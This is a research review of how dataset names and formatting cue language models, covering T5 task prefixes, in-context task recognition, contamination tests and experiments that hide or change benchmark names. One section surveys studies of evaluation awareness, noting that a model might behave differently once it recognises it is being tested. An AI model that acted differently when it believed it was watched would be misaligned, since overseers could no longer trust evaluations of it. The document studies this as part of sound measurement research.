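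These two papers are too recent for GPT-4 to have learned from them, but older papers contain the same kind of information. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model T5, provides almost all of it for SST-2, and the main omission is the labelling rules. The paper lists SST-2 under sentiment analysis and groups other GLUE tasks by type, with MRPC and QQP both under paraphrasing. One appendix prints an SST-2 sentence with its label, and another gives the scores of many T5 variants on each dataset. The baseline model gets 92.68% on SST-2 and 76.28% on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks have two labels, so the scores suggest that SST-2 is easier. However, they come from models fine-tuned on the tasks' training data, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty for a zero-shot model.

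Names also become tied to tasks when developers train one model on many tasks and put the dataset's name in the input. T5 treats every task as reading one text and writing another, with a prefix to specify the task. Some prefixes describe the task, such as "translate English to German:", but those for the GLUE datasets are dataset names. For example, an SST-2 input begins "sst2 sentence: it confirms fincher 's status as a film maker", and the target output is "positive".

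T5's developers fine-tuned it on a mixture of all the GLUE tasks, so the model needed a way to tell them apart. Two of the tasks have one sentence per item: CoLA, which asks whether the sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2, which asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative. Their prefixes are "cola sentence:" and "sst2 sentence:", and the same sentence could be "acceptable" with the first and "negative" with the second. The developers found that the exact wording of a prefix made little difference, so they did not study it extensively. This suggests that the model learned in training which task each prefix indicated, and that an invented code might have worked about as well after the same training.

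A dataset's name can also work as an instruction when the text comes from another dataset. A tutorial from PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, puts "sst2 sentence" in front of IMDB reviews so that T5 will classify their sentiment.

A selector's job is closer to describing a dataset than to performing a task when given its name. T5 could classify every SST-2 sentence correctly without being able to state that the sentences come from film reviews. A selector's knowledge is therefore more likely to come from web text than from prefix training. Prefix training matters more for evaluated models, and it is a larger problem there because T5 learned what "sst2" means from SST-2's own training set, which contains thousands of labelled examples.

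### Recognising a task from examples

Research on few-shot prompts offers a partial analogy for how a name might work. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) took up a question that Brown and colleagues had left open and tried to separate two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and label words, then applies what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, it learns the connection between inputs and labels from the examples.

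They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets, including sentiment and toxicity tasks, with three kinds of examples:

- Correct labels let the model use both recognition and learning.
- Random labels come from the normal label set, but chance decides which example gets which. A glowing review might carry the label "negative". The pairings teach nothing useful, but the reviews and the label words still reveal the task, so this condition isolates recognition.
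- Abstract labels replace "positive" and "negative" with numbers, letters or symbols, and the prompt contains no instruction. The model has to learn from the pairings what each symbol means. Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt, because models already associated "0" with negative.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and the prompts got longer. Given only eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest models, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat guessing by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Correct labels gave these models no significant advantage over random ones with that few examples.

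Accuracy with abstract labels was mostly lower at first, but it rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model also improved but still did worse with abstract labels. In the GPT-3 models, accuracy rose more steeply for sentiment than for natural language inference, the category that includes RTE.

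The abstract condition may not completely isolate learning. A model could recognise a sentiment task from the pairing of one symbol with favourable reviews, then translate its usual answers into the new symbols. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call learning may partly be an advanced form of recognition.

The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so its size thresholds are mainly of historical interest. Later work has shown that recognition is less uniform than the flat average suggests. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, looked inside models of up to 40 billion parameters for a word that describes the task, such as "capital" when the examples pair countries with their capitals. They counted a task as recognised when the model's internal state ranked this word highly.

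By this measure, the models recognised SST-2 but not TREC, which sorts questions by type, or EmoContext, which classifies emotions, even when all the labels were correct. The measure may understate recognition of TREC, since no single word describes its task as well as "capital" describes the task of naming capitals. For the tasks the models recognised, one example raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level, and further examples added little. In one test, replacing the capitals with "bar" and "foo" removed the internal signal for "capital", which supports Pan and colleagues' assumption that abstract labels suppress recognition.

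Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested saved versions of models from different points in pre-training. They found that recognition and learning often compete, with one improving while the other gets worse. Models with more intense competition tended to end up worse at few-shot tasks (correlation −0.59). Among models trained the same way, larger ones generally had less intense competition, although it started earlier.

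All of this research concerns recognition from examples, so it applies to dataset names only by analogy. Like a prompt with random labels, a name can point to a task without teaching it. But the random-label prompt still includes film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", which would reveal a sentiment task even to a model that had never seen the name SST-2. The experiments also show that models recognise a type of task, not a particular dataset. A 350-million-parameter model's success with examples is therefore no evidence that it would understand the name.

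### Recognising a benchmark without its name

Models can also recognise test material when nobody names the dataset. Most of the evidence comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers study it because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Their experiments also show which features make a benchmark recognisable.

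In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where chance is 0.5. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. Recognising that a transcript comes from a test is also much easier than recognising that it comes from MMLU.

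Much of this ability, at least in smaller models, seems to come from the format of the questions. In typical experiments, the test items are multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems and the real requests are casual messages, so a model can tell them apart by format alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the effects of format and purpose. She trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish ordinary user requests from items in MMLU, GSM8K and a science benchmark.

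Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but none of the free-form items from a dialogue benchmark. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the structure of a question affected the probe's classifications far more than its style did.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, it mistook only 7.2% of the rewritten requests for tests. It also classified every dialogue item as a test, although each was only the opening turn of a conversation. She interprets this as the probe learning the purpose of the prompts. But the training data included other items from the same dialogue benchmark, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset's style rather than what makes a prompt a test.

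Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to test models by their answers rather than with a probe. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 open models had an AUROC of 0.714. On the prompts that separated format from purpose, the best result was 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at detection fell to about chance (Gemma-2-9B-Instruct dropped from 0.676 to 0.508). These models are fairly small, so the strongest current ones may depend less on format.

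Models' own reasoning also suggests that format matters more than fame. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, counted how often Qwen3.5-27B remarked, without being asked, that it seemed to be answering a test question. It did so on 44.5% of BIG-Bench Hard items and 34.5% of MMLU items, but on only 4% of items from IFEval, a well-known test of instruction-following. The rate for real conversations was 7.5%. If fame alone were enough, the rate for IFEval should have been higher. They point to the structured answer formats of benchmarks such as MMLU as the main cue.

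Some models name benchmarks in their reasoning. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. One category of explanation was explicit recall of a benchmark, such as GSM8K or the programming test SWE-bench. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90% of the reasoning relied on format or artificial-looking details, and recall was negligible. In models of around 12 billion parameters, recall and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt together made up about 35%. However, a model may mention GSM8K without having recognised the item, because the prompt is a school maths problem and GSM8K is the best-known benchmark of that kind.

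A model's silence is not good evidence that it failed to recognise a test either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish benchmark prompts from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark prompts gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal difference could again be partly due to format.

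Removing a dataset's name from a prompt therefore may not hide the dataset. SST-2's sentences have a distinctive look. The one in the T5 paper is entirely in lower case and has a space before the apostrophe in "fincher 's". A model that has seen thousands of such sentences might recognise another, and it might recognise a GSM8K solution by its four hash signs. The experiments on evaluation awareness show that models pick up on formatting, but none shows that models can reliably use it to identify a particular dataset.

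Selectors can have the same problem if a researcher replaces names with descriptions. "Sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative" almost defines SST-2.

This affects how to interpret experiments that hide the dataset's name. If a model does worse without the name, and nothing else in the prompt has changed, then the name was helping it. If its performance stays the same, it may not have needed the name, or it may have recognised the dataset from the items.

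## Experiments that add or change a dataset's name

### Completing an item with and without the name

In an early experiment of this kind, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trained on seven well-known datasets. They had no access to the training data, so they gave each model the beginning of a dataset item and checked whether it could reproduce the rest, using two prompts for each item. The "guided instruction" names the dataset and the split (training, validation or test) that contains the item, while the "general instruction" names neither.

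One of their items comes from WNLI, a GLUE task about whether one text follows from another. Sentence 1 of the item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." Both prompts include this text and the label "entailment", which means that Sentence 2 follows from it. The rest of the prompt differs:

| | Guided instruction | General instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the item | The validation split of WNLI | Not given |
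| What the model should write | Sentence 2 exactly as it stands in the dataset | A Sentence 2 that fits Sentence 1 and the label |
| GPT-4's completion | "The cat waited at the top." | "The cat was at the top of the tree", plus a mention of the chase |

The guided completion is identical to the sentence in WNLI. Golchin and Surdeanu scored less clear-cut cases with two measures of overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. GPT-4's general completion has 15 words and shares five of the original's six in order, so the usual formula gives it 2 × 5/(15 + 6), or about 0.48, compared with 1 for an exact match. The other measure, BLEURT, uses a trained model to score similarity of meaning and fluency.

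For each split, Golchin and Surdeanu drew ten items and averaged the scores under each instruction. They called the split contaminated if the guided average was significantly higher in a bootstrap test. They also tried a rule that used only the guided completions. GPT-4 compared these with the originals, and the split was called contaminated if it found at least one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten. Two human judges applied the same rule.

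The table shows the ROUGE-L averages for the test splits, or the validation splits for RTE and WNLI. An asterisk marks a significant increase.

| Dataset | GPT-4: general | GPT-4: guided | GPT-4: enough matches for the judges? | GPT-3.5: general | GPT-3.5: guided | GPT-3.5: enough matches for the judges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.16 | No | 0.13 | 0.14 | No |
| AG News | 0.16 | 0.37* | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20* | No |
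| Yelp | 0.15 | 0.16 | No | 0.11 | 0.14* | No |
| RTE | 0.31 | 0.34 | No | 0.23 | 0.31 | No |
| WNLI | 0.36 | 0.63* | Yes | 0.32 | 0.42* | No |
| SAMSum | 0.12 | 0.15 | No | 0.13 | 0.17 | No |
| XSum | 0.23 | 0.38* | Yes | 0.18 | 0.23 | Yes |

GPT-4's average rose from 0.21 to 0.33 over all 14 splits, including the training splits. The ROUGE-L rule agreed with the judges on 13 splits for GPT-4 but on only seven for GPT-3.5. For GPT-3.5, it flagged both splits of AG News, Yelp and WNLI, where the judges found too few matches, and missed the XSum test split, where they found enough.

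GPT-3.5's false alarms suggest that the guided instruction can bring a completion closer to the original even when the model doesn't recall the item. In WNLI, Sentence 2 typically repeats part of Sentence 1 with a noun in place of a pronoun. A model that knows this only through guideline contamination can turn "It waited at the top" into "The cat waited at the top" without ever having seen the item.

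The names may not explain all of the higher score under the guided instruction. That instruction also requires the exact wording, while the general one allows any sentence that fits, so a model that had memorised the item would be less likely to recite it in response to the general instruction. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain a higher guided score, because they treat the dataset and split names as the only difference between the instructions. A better control would require the original wording in both prompts and remove only the names.

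The rule based on matches did better, agreeing with the judges on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-3.5. However, the judges looked at the same completions, so this mostly shows that GPT-4 can tell when two texts match, and doesn't confirm that the splits were in the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu also trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one item from each exactly. The training text included the dataset's title and split with every item, so this was a favourable case for recall by name.

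None of these scores measures accuracy on the task. Both WNLI prompts already contain the label a model would normally have to work out. At most, the comparison isolates the name's effect on how well a model recalls text.

The results are also dated, since they describe the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers still use completion tests, often without a dataset name, and have learned more about how they fail. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) gave seven open-weight models the beginnings of maths problems and found that short endings are often guessable. With 60% of each problem in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely reproduced the rest for 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. With 80% in the prompt, the models exactly completed 6.2% of problems from a 2026 competition that none of them could have seen in training.

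Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete, and "The cat waited at the top" has only six. Comparing results with those from the general instruction partly guards against lucky guesses, because a guessable ending should be guessable under both instructions. The rule that requires only one exact match lacks this baseline. Anand instead uses other models as the baseline, counting a completion only if models from other families mostly failed to produce it. This lowers the rate from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

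### The Data Contamination Quiz

By November 2023, a newer version of GPT-4 often refused to complete dataset items on copyright grounds. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) avoids this problem by asking models to recognise an item instead of reproducing it. Each question names a dataset and split and offers five options: the original item, three copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". The model answers with a single letter.

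In one question about XSum, a collection of news summaries, the original reports that the hotel chain Premier Inn "has announced it is investing £35m", while one of the copies reports that it has "revealed it is allocating" the money. All four texts mean the same thing, so a model has to know the original wording to pick it out reliably. Random guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time.

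Models also choose some answer positions more often than others, regardless of what the options contain. To measure this, Golchin and Surdeanu first run a quiz that offers four altered copies of each item but not the original. On 100 items from the AG News training split, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. If the original were in position A, some of GPT-4's correct answers might reflect its bias towards A.

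They therefore put the original only in positions that the model chose less often than chance. GPT-4 picked the original 88 times out of 100 when it was in position B, 80 times in C and 75 times in D. They report the highest rate, 88%, as the maximum contamination. When they replaced the original in position B with a new altered copy, GPT-4 still never chose B.

The minimum estimate corrects for any remaining preference:

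κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picked the original, and pₑ is how often it picked the same position when the original was absent. For position B in the AG News quiz, pₑ is zero, so the minimum is also 88%. On WNLI's 71 validation items, GPT-4's figures correspond to picking the original 36 times, and picking the same position seven times when the original was absent. The maximum is then 36/71, or 50.7%, and the minimum is (36 − 7)/(71 − 7), or 45.3%.

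Models can score well below the 20% chance level on unfamiliar items. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 2% to 5% on items from two datasets that were too new to be in their training data. They could choose "none", and the original was in positions they tended to avoid. A score of 15% may therefore still reflect some recognition. The low scores also make it less likely that models pick originals simply because the originals read more naturally than the copies, although this control did not include GPT-4.

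The quiz and the completion test can give very different results. GPT-4 recognised 80% of the Yelp test items and 82% of the IMDB items, but reproduced none of them. For XSum, it recognised 95% and reproduced 7%. Some difference is expected, because recognising a text is easier than reciting it.

Unlike the completion test, the quiz has no version without the dataset's name. Its instructions tell the model to choose "none" if it does not know the dataset, so a model that remembers an item could still choose "none" because it does not recognise the name. Changing the name while keeping the items would show how much the score depends on the name.

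### The same items under two names

The clearest comparison of this kind comes from *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit from October 2026. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues gave the quiz to seven open-weight models, using 100 items from each of 85 language versions of eight datasets. Two of the datasets, MGSM and AfriMGSM, consist of GSM8K maths problems and their translations. Their English samples contained the same 100 problems, character for character, so the quiz tested the same items under two names.

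Replacing the name AfriMGSM with MGSM changed a model's recognition rate by an average of 9.7 percentage points, ignoring direction. The change ranged from 1 point for Aya-Expanse-8B to 23 points for Gemma-3-12B. Uppadhyay and colleagues say that contamination cannot explain these differences, since a model's exposure to the problems was the same in both runs, but this does not prove that the name caused them.

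The average English recognition rate was slightly lower under the name MGSM (44.0%) than under AfriMGSM (45.7%), although MGSM came out in 2022 and AfriMGSM in 2024. If a famous name helps a model recall items, MGSM should have had the higher rate. The absolute changes across the seven models add up to about 68 points, and the net change is a loss of 12. If these averages come from the same runs, some models must have gained a total of about 28 points under MGSM while others lost about 40.

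A name could still affect each model differently, depending on what its training data contained about the two datasets. Neither name is an ideal cue, because the problems have been on the web longest under a third name, GSM8K, which the comparison did not include.

Chance could also account for much of the variation. A recognition rate of 45% on 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and its absolute size would average 5.6 points even if the name had no effect. The six models other than Gemma-3-12B average 7.5 points, which is not much more. Gemma's 23-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, because by this calculation at least one of seven models would show a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

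However, the calculation treats the two runs as separate random samples, although they used the same problems. If the altered copies, answer positions and model settings also stayed the same, repeating a run under the same name should give almost the same answers. Even a small difference between the two runs could then be a real effect of the name on these 100 problems, though it might not hold for other problems.

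If the copies or positions changed, that alone could have moved the scores. In the AG News example, moving the original from position B to D lowered GPT-4's score by 13 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues write that they changed only the label, but they don't say in the main text or the quiz appendix whether the copies and positions stayed fixed. They also report each model's best result across the positions they tried, which adds another source of variation. They don't report repeating the quiz under the same name, which would have been the simplest way to measure the noise.

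A paired test would make better use of the data, because it compares a model's two answers to each problem. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, use one, McNemar's test, in a five-option quiz about rows of data tables. They compare a model with guessing strategies on the same questions. For the two names, the test would count the problems that a model got right only under AfriMGSM (b) and only under MGSM (c). It would ignore the rest. If the name made no difference, b and c should be similar, and

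z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

should rarely be above 2 or below −2.

A 10-point difference would pass this threshold only if fewer than 25 of the 100 answers had switched between right and wrong. Gemma's 23-point difference would pass however many had switched, since 23/√99 is about 2.3. But Gemma's difference is the largest of seven models, so its threshold should be stricter, at about 2.7. It would pass that if fewer than about 73 answers had switched. Uppadhyay and colleagues do not give these counts. Gemma's result is probably more than chance, but without the missing details, it could come from the copies or positions as well as from the name. The 9.7-point average is weak evidence that names matter.

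Individual quiz scores appear to be imprecise, and Uppadhyay and colleagues advise treating them as approximate. The altered copies add to the imprecision, because in eight of the 85 language versions GPT-4.1 changed the originals so little that the quiz was nearly unsolvable. The researchers' finding that older datasets show more contamination than newer ones rests mainly on a different test.

Removing the dataset's name from Uppadhyay and colleagues' quiz would stop models from reacting to the name instead of the item, but the quiz relies on the name as a cue for recognition. Without it, models would have to choose which of four nearly identical texts comes from an unspecified dataset.

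A researcher could run both versions with the same copies and positions to measure how much the name contributes. A version with an invented name would keep the form of the question but give the model nothing to recall, and one with "GSM8K" would test the most likely cue. Each version should run at least twice. An unfamiliar name would probably not lower the scores just by making models choose "none", because most of the seven models almost never chose that option.

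### Does the name improve accuracy?

A name could help a model recognise items without making it better at the task. No published experiment seems to have compared a model's accuracy with and without the dataset's name while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, where they added the title of the paper behind each dataset to the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-OA, a 30-billion-parameter open model, to classify tweets from six datasets, for example as hate speech or sarcasm. One version of the prompt told the model to recall the paper.

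Adding the title lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.6 to 11.3 points on five of the six datasets, compared with a basic prompt that also put the instruction before the tweet. On the sixth, hate speech, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. LLaMA-OA's accuracy rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell by 14.4 points on hate speech.

LLaMA-OA's largest gain, a rise in accuracy on sarcasm from 64.4% to 78.1%, is misleading because 78.1% of the tweets in that dataset are not sarcastic. Its macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, fell from 54.8 to 43.9, the score a model would get by answering "not sarcasm" every time. The bragging scores follow the same pattern. The title seems to have pushed the model towards the more common label.

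A paper's title is also a different cue from a dataset's name. The hate-speech title, for instance, includes the phrase "hate speech detection on twitter", which describes the task even to a model that was not trained on the paper. Mu and colleagues found that both models could recall papers from before September 2021, and planned to use titles only for datasets older than that. Yet their results include the bragging and sarcasm datasets, both from 2022. Adding the title lowered GPT-3.5's score by 4.5 points on bragging and 10.1 on sarcasm, although the model had probably not been trained on either paper. A title can evidently change a model's answers even when the model doesn't recall the paper, and a dataset name might do the same.

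*Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar test with the names of metrics, the formulas for scoring a model's output. Models calculated a score by following rules in the prompt, so they had little need to recall the metric's formula. Replacing the metric's real name with "NLP score" made little difference to their accuracy. A selector that sees only task names must rely on what it recalls about the tasks, so this result does not show that names are unimportant for choosing tasks.

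Some methods use dataset names together with other information to improve accuracy. In *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023), one model writes instructions for a task and another follows them. The first model receives the dataset's name, the possible answers and a few unlabelled examples, and the system also searches the web for the name. For IMDB, the search returned a page about the dataset. The researchers used an alias for GSM8K and one other dataset because they found the original names unhelpful. Any gain in accuracy could come from the name, the web pages or the examples.

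The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could ask a model to classify SST-2's 1,821 test sentences with three versions of a prompt: one with no dataset name, one with "SST-2", and one with an invented name of similar length. The invented name would show whether the extra words alone changed the answers. If adding the real name switched 5% of the answers (about 91) between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about √91/1,821, or half a percentage point. The effect may be small for SST-2, so a dataset with unusual labelling rules would be a useful second case.

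## Experiments that hide the name

Three studies have also tested the effect of famous names by disguising material that usually comes with one. In a study of programming agents in data-science competitions, the disguise made no measurable difference. In a study of classifying rows in tables, accuracy fell by about six points on datasets the model had memorised. In the third study, a model made useful forecasts of benchmark scores without any names.

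### Disguised Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished data-science competitions from the website Kaggle into a test for AI agents. For each competition, the agent reads the description and has up to 24 hours to write and run code that trains a model and predicts the answers. It earns a medal if its score would have won one on the original leaderboard. The rules forbid agents from writing predictions out of their own knowledge, so remembered answers should not help. A remembered strategy could still help, because winners often describe their methods in Kaggle's discussion forums.

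Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to hide where the competitions came from. They removed the competition names, all mentions of Kaggle and any text not essential to the task. GPT-4o then attempted the disguised competitions using AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its code. Over ten runs of the whole benchmark, it won medals in 8.4% of attempts (standard error 1.0 points). With the original descriptions, it won medals in 8.5% (standard error 0.6 points).

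These figures do not rule out a fairly large effect. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals, to a gain of 2.2. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the true loss was about 3.3 points, or nearly two medals in five. Judging by the spread between runs, a test for a one-point loss would need about 160 runs with each set of descriptions, each taking up to 1,800 GPU-hours.

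Medals are also a coarse measure. In the paper's main experiment, GPT-4o won medals in 19% of attempts at the 22 easiest competitions, but in only 3.2% at the 38 of medium difficulty and 5.6% at the 15 hardest. Hiding the name could therefore hardly lower its medal rate on most of the benchmark. Even in an easy competition, knowing the name might improve a solution, but not enough to win a medal. Comparing the raw scores in each competition would have revealed more from the same runs.

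The disguise seems easy to see through in the one example that Chan and colleagues print. The competition, CHAMPS Scalar Coupling, asks for predictions of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. The rewritten description leaves out the host universities, the prizes, the deadlines and the scientific background. It keeps the column name "scalar_coupling_constant", file names such as "mulliken_charges.csv", and the row numbers in the sample submission, which start at 2324604. Anyone who had read the winners' posts would have seen some of these details before. Chan and colleagues do not report asking GPT-4o to name the disguised competitions, which would have shown how many it still recognised.

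Models can sometimes name a dataset from its column names and a few rows. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), a study of privacy-protecting substitutes for real data, tested several models this way on three datasets, using the first few rows of each. Every model named the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US government survey. Some named a second dataset, but none identified the third, for which they offered plausible names based on the survey questions. The models did worse at the reverse task. Given a dataset's name and first few columns, none could list the remaining columns correctly, although for the ACS they produced some of them, but in the wrong order.

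The rewriting also made the descriptions much shorter. If that helped GPT-4o find the important details, it could have cancelled out a small loss from removing the names. In *ML²B*, Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025) found that wording affects results. They ran DeepSeek-Reasoner with AIDE three times on each of ten competitions, comparing MLE-bench's disguised descriptions with their own structured ones. The structured descriptions gave better results in five competitions. With the disguised descriptions, one of the three runs failed in each of five competitions, while no run failed with the structured ones. They conclude that clear descriptions help comprehension without encouraging shortcuts from memory. But they did not test MLE-bench's original descriptions, so they could not measure the effect of disguising them.

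Chan and colleagues also looked for contamination without changing the descriptions. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. For a document of T tokens (words or pieces of words), familiarity is the average probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

familiarity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)/T

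They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's score, measured on a scale from the sample submission's score to the gold-medal threshold. This measure is finer than medals, but with 75 competitions, a correlation weaker than about 0.23 would not have been statistically significant. Familiarity is also an imperfect measure of training exposure, because a model can easily predict a page full of stock phrases even if it has never seen the page. If the most discussed competitions were also the hardest, their difficulty could have hidden a benefit from familiarity.

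The experiment covers only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for later models. In the same paper, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts, so its score would have had more room to fall under a disguise. No one seems to have repeated the full comparison with a newer model, and recent studies of Kaggle agents check for contamination in other ways. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's code with public solutions to 30 MLE-bench tasks. Even the closest matches between the agent's code and a public solution were less alike than the closest matches between two human solutions. This is good evidence that the agent didn't copy code, but it could still have recalled a winning strategy and written its own code for it. *TML-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem by using competitions that began no earlier than late October 2025,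 after the training cutoffs of all the models it tests.

### Tables with altered names and numbers

*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) studied classification of tabular data, in which a model predicts one column of a row from the others. In the Iris dataset, the model predicts a flower's species from four measurements. In Adult, it predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

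GPT-4 had memorised large parts of several well-known tables. When given consecutive rows, it reproduced the next one exactly in 125 of 136 cases for Iris, 222 of 250 for Titanic (a list of the ship's passengers) and none of 250 for Adult. It had, however, memorised the first rows of the Adult file, which often appear in online notebooks.

Bordt and colleagues then gave each model 20 labelled rows and asked it to classify another, with the data in four formats. The table shows the first flower in Iris in each format.

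| Format | Does the prompt name the dataset? | Column labels | Measurements | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | "sepal_length" and so on | 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2 | "Iris-setosa" |
| Perturbed | Yes | As in the original | 5.2, 3.4, 1.3, 0.2 | "Iris-setosa" |
| Task | No | "Length of Sepal (cm)" and so on | 5.21, 3.43, 1.30, 0.19 | "Setosa" |
| Statistical | No | X1 to X4 | 2.65, −2.76, 4.69, 4.33 | 0 |

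The perturbed format changes numbers by about 1% and replaces identifiers such as people's names. The task format drops the dataset's name, rewords the labels and alters the numbers again. For Iris, dropping the name hides very little, because the new instruction still identifies the flowers as irises. It also gives the number of species as four, although the dataset has three.

These are GPT-4's accuracies. The table omits Spaceship Titanic, a synthetic dataset about a fictional event.

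| Dataset | Memorised? | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Yes | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult | First rows only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Wine | Yes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Iris | Yes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ACS Income | No evidence | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU | No evidence | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
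| FICO | No evidence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel | No evidence | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 scores an average of 6.4 points lower in the task format than in the original format on the first five datasets, in line with the six-point drop that Bordt and colleagues report. On the other four, it scores about one point higher. Bordt and colleagues conclude that memorisation inflates scores on popular datasets. On Titanic, for example, GPT-4 beats logistic regression, a standard statistical method, by 17 points in the original format but by only one point in the task format.

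Titanic accounts for half of the total drop, and most of its loss occurs while the prompt still names the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic falls by 14 points in the perturbed format, which changes digits and also replaces the passengers' names. A passenger's name makes it easy to look up whether that person survived. GPT-4 seems to have relied far more on details in the rows than on the dataset's name.

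Comparing the perturbed and task formats comes closest to isolating the effect of the dataset's name, because both contain altered numbers but only the perturbed format includes the name. Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, so the two steps can be compared across four models. The figures are average changes on the five popular datasets, in percentage points.

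| Model | Original to perturbed | Perturbed to task | Original to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −4.0 | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.2 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.8 |

The models score between 1.2 and 2.4 points lower on average after the step that removes the name, but that step also changes labels and categories ("United-States" becomes "USA", for instance), which may explain some of the drop. Bordt and colleagues checked that conventional classifiers do about as well in every format, so the changes did not make the underlying problem harder. A language model may still perform better with one set of labels than with another.

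Most of the accuracy loss from the perturbed to the task format comes from Adult and Wine. All four models also got worse on Titanic, but only by one or two points. The loss on Adult is notable because changing the digits had not lowered any model's accuracy, and GPT-4 could not reproduce the dataset's rows. GPT-4 loses two points on Adult, GPT-3.5 loses three and Llama loses six. On ACS Income, which was designed to resemble Adult, they lose one, none and one. The models may have been using information specific to Adult, either from its name or from distinctive column labels such as "fnlwgt", which the task format also replaces.

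A fifth format could separate these explanations by pairing the perturbed table, which keeps its original labels, with an instruction that does not name the dataset. Any difference in results from the perturbed format would then come from the instruction alone. Bordt and colleagues estimate that repeating all their OpenAI experiments would cost about $1,000, so adding this format would be cheap.

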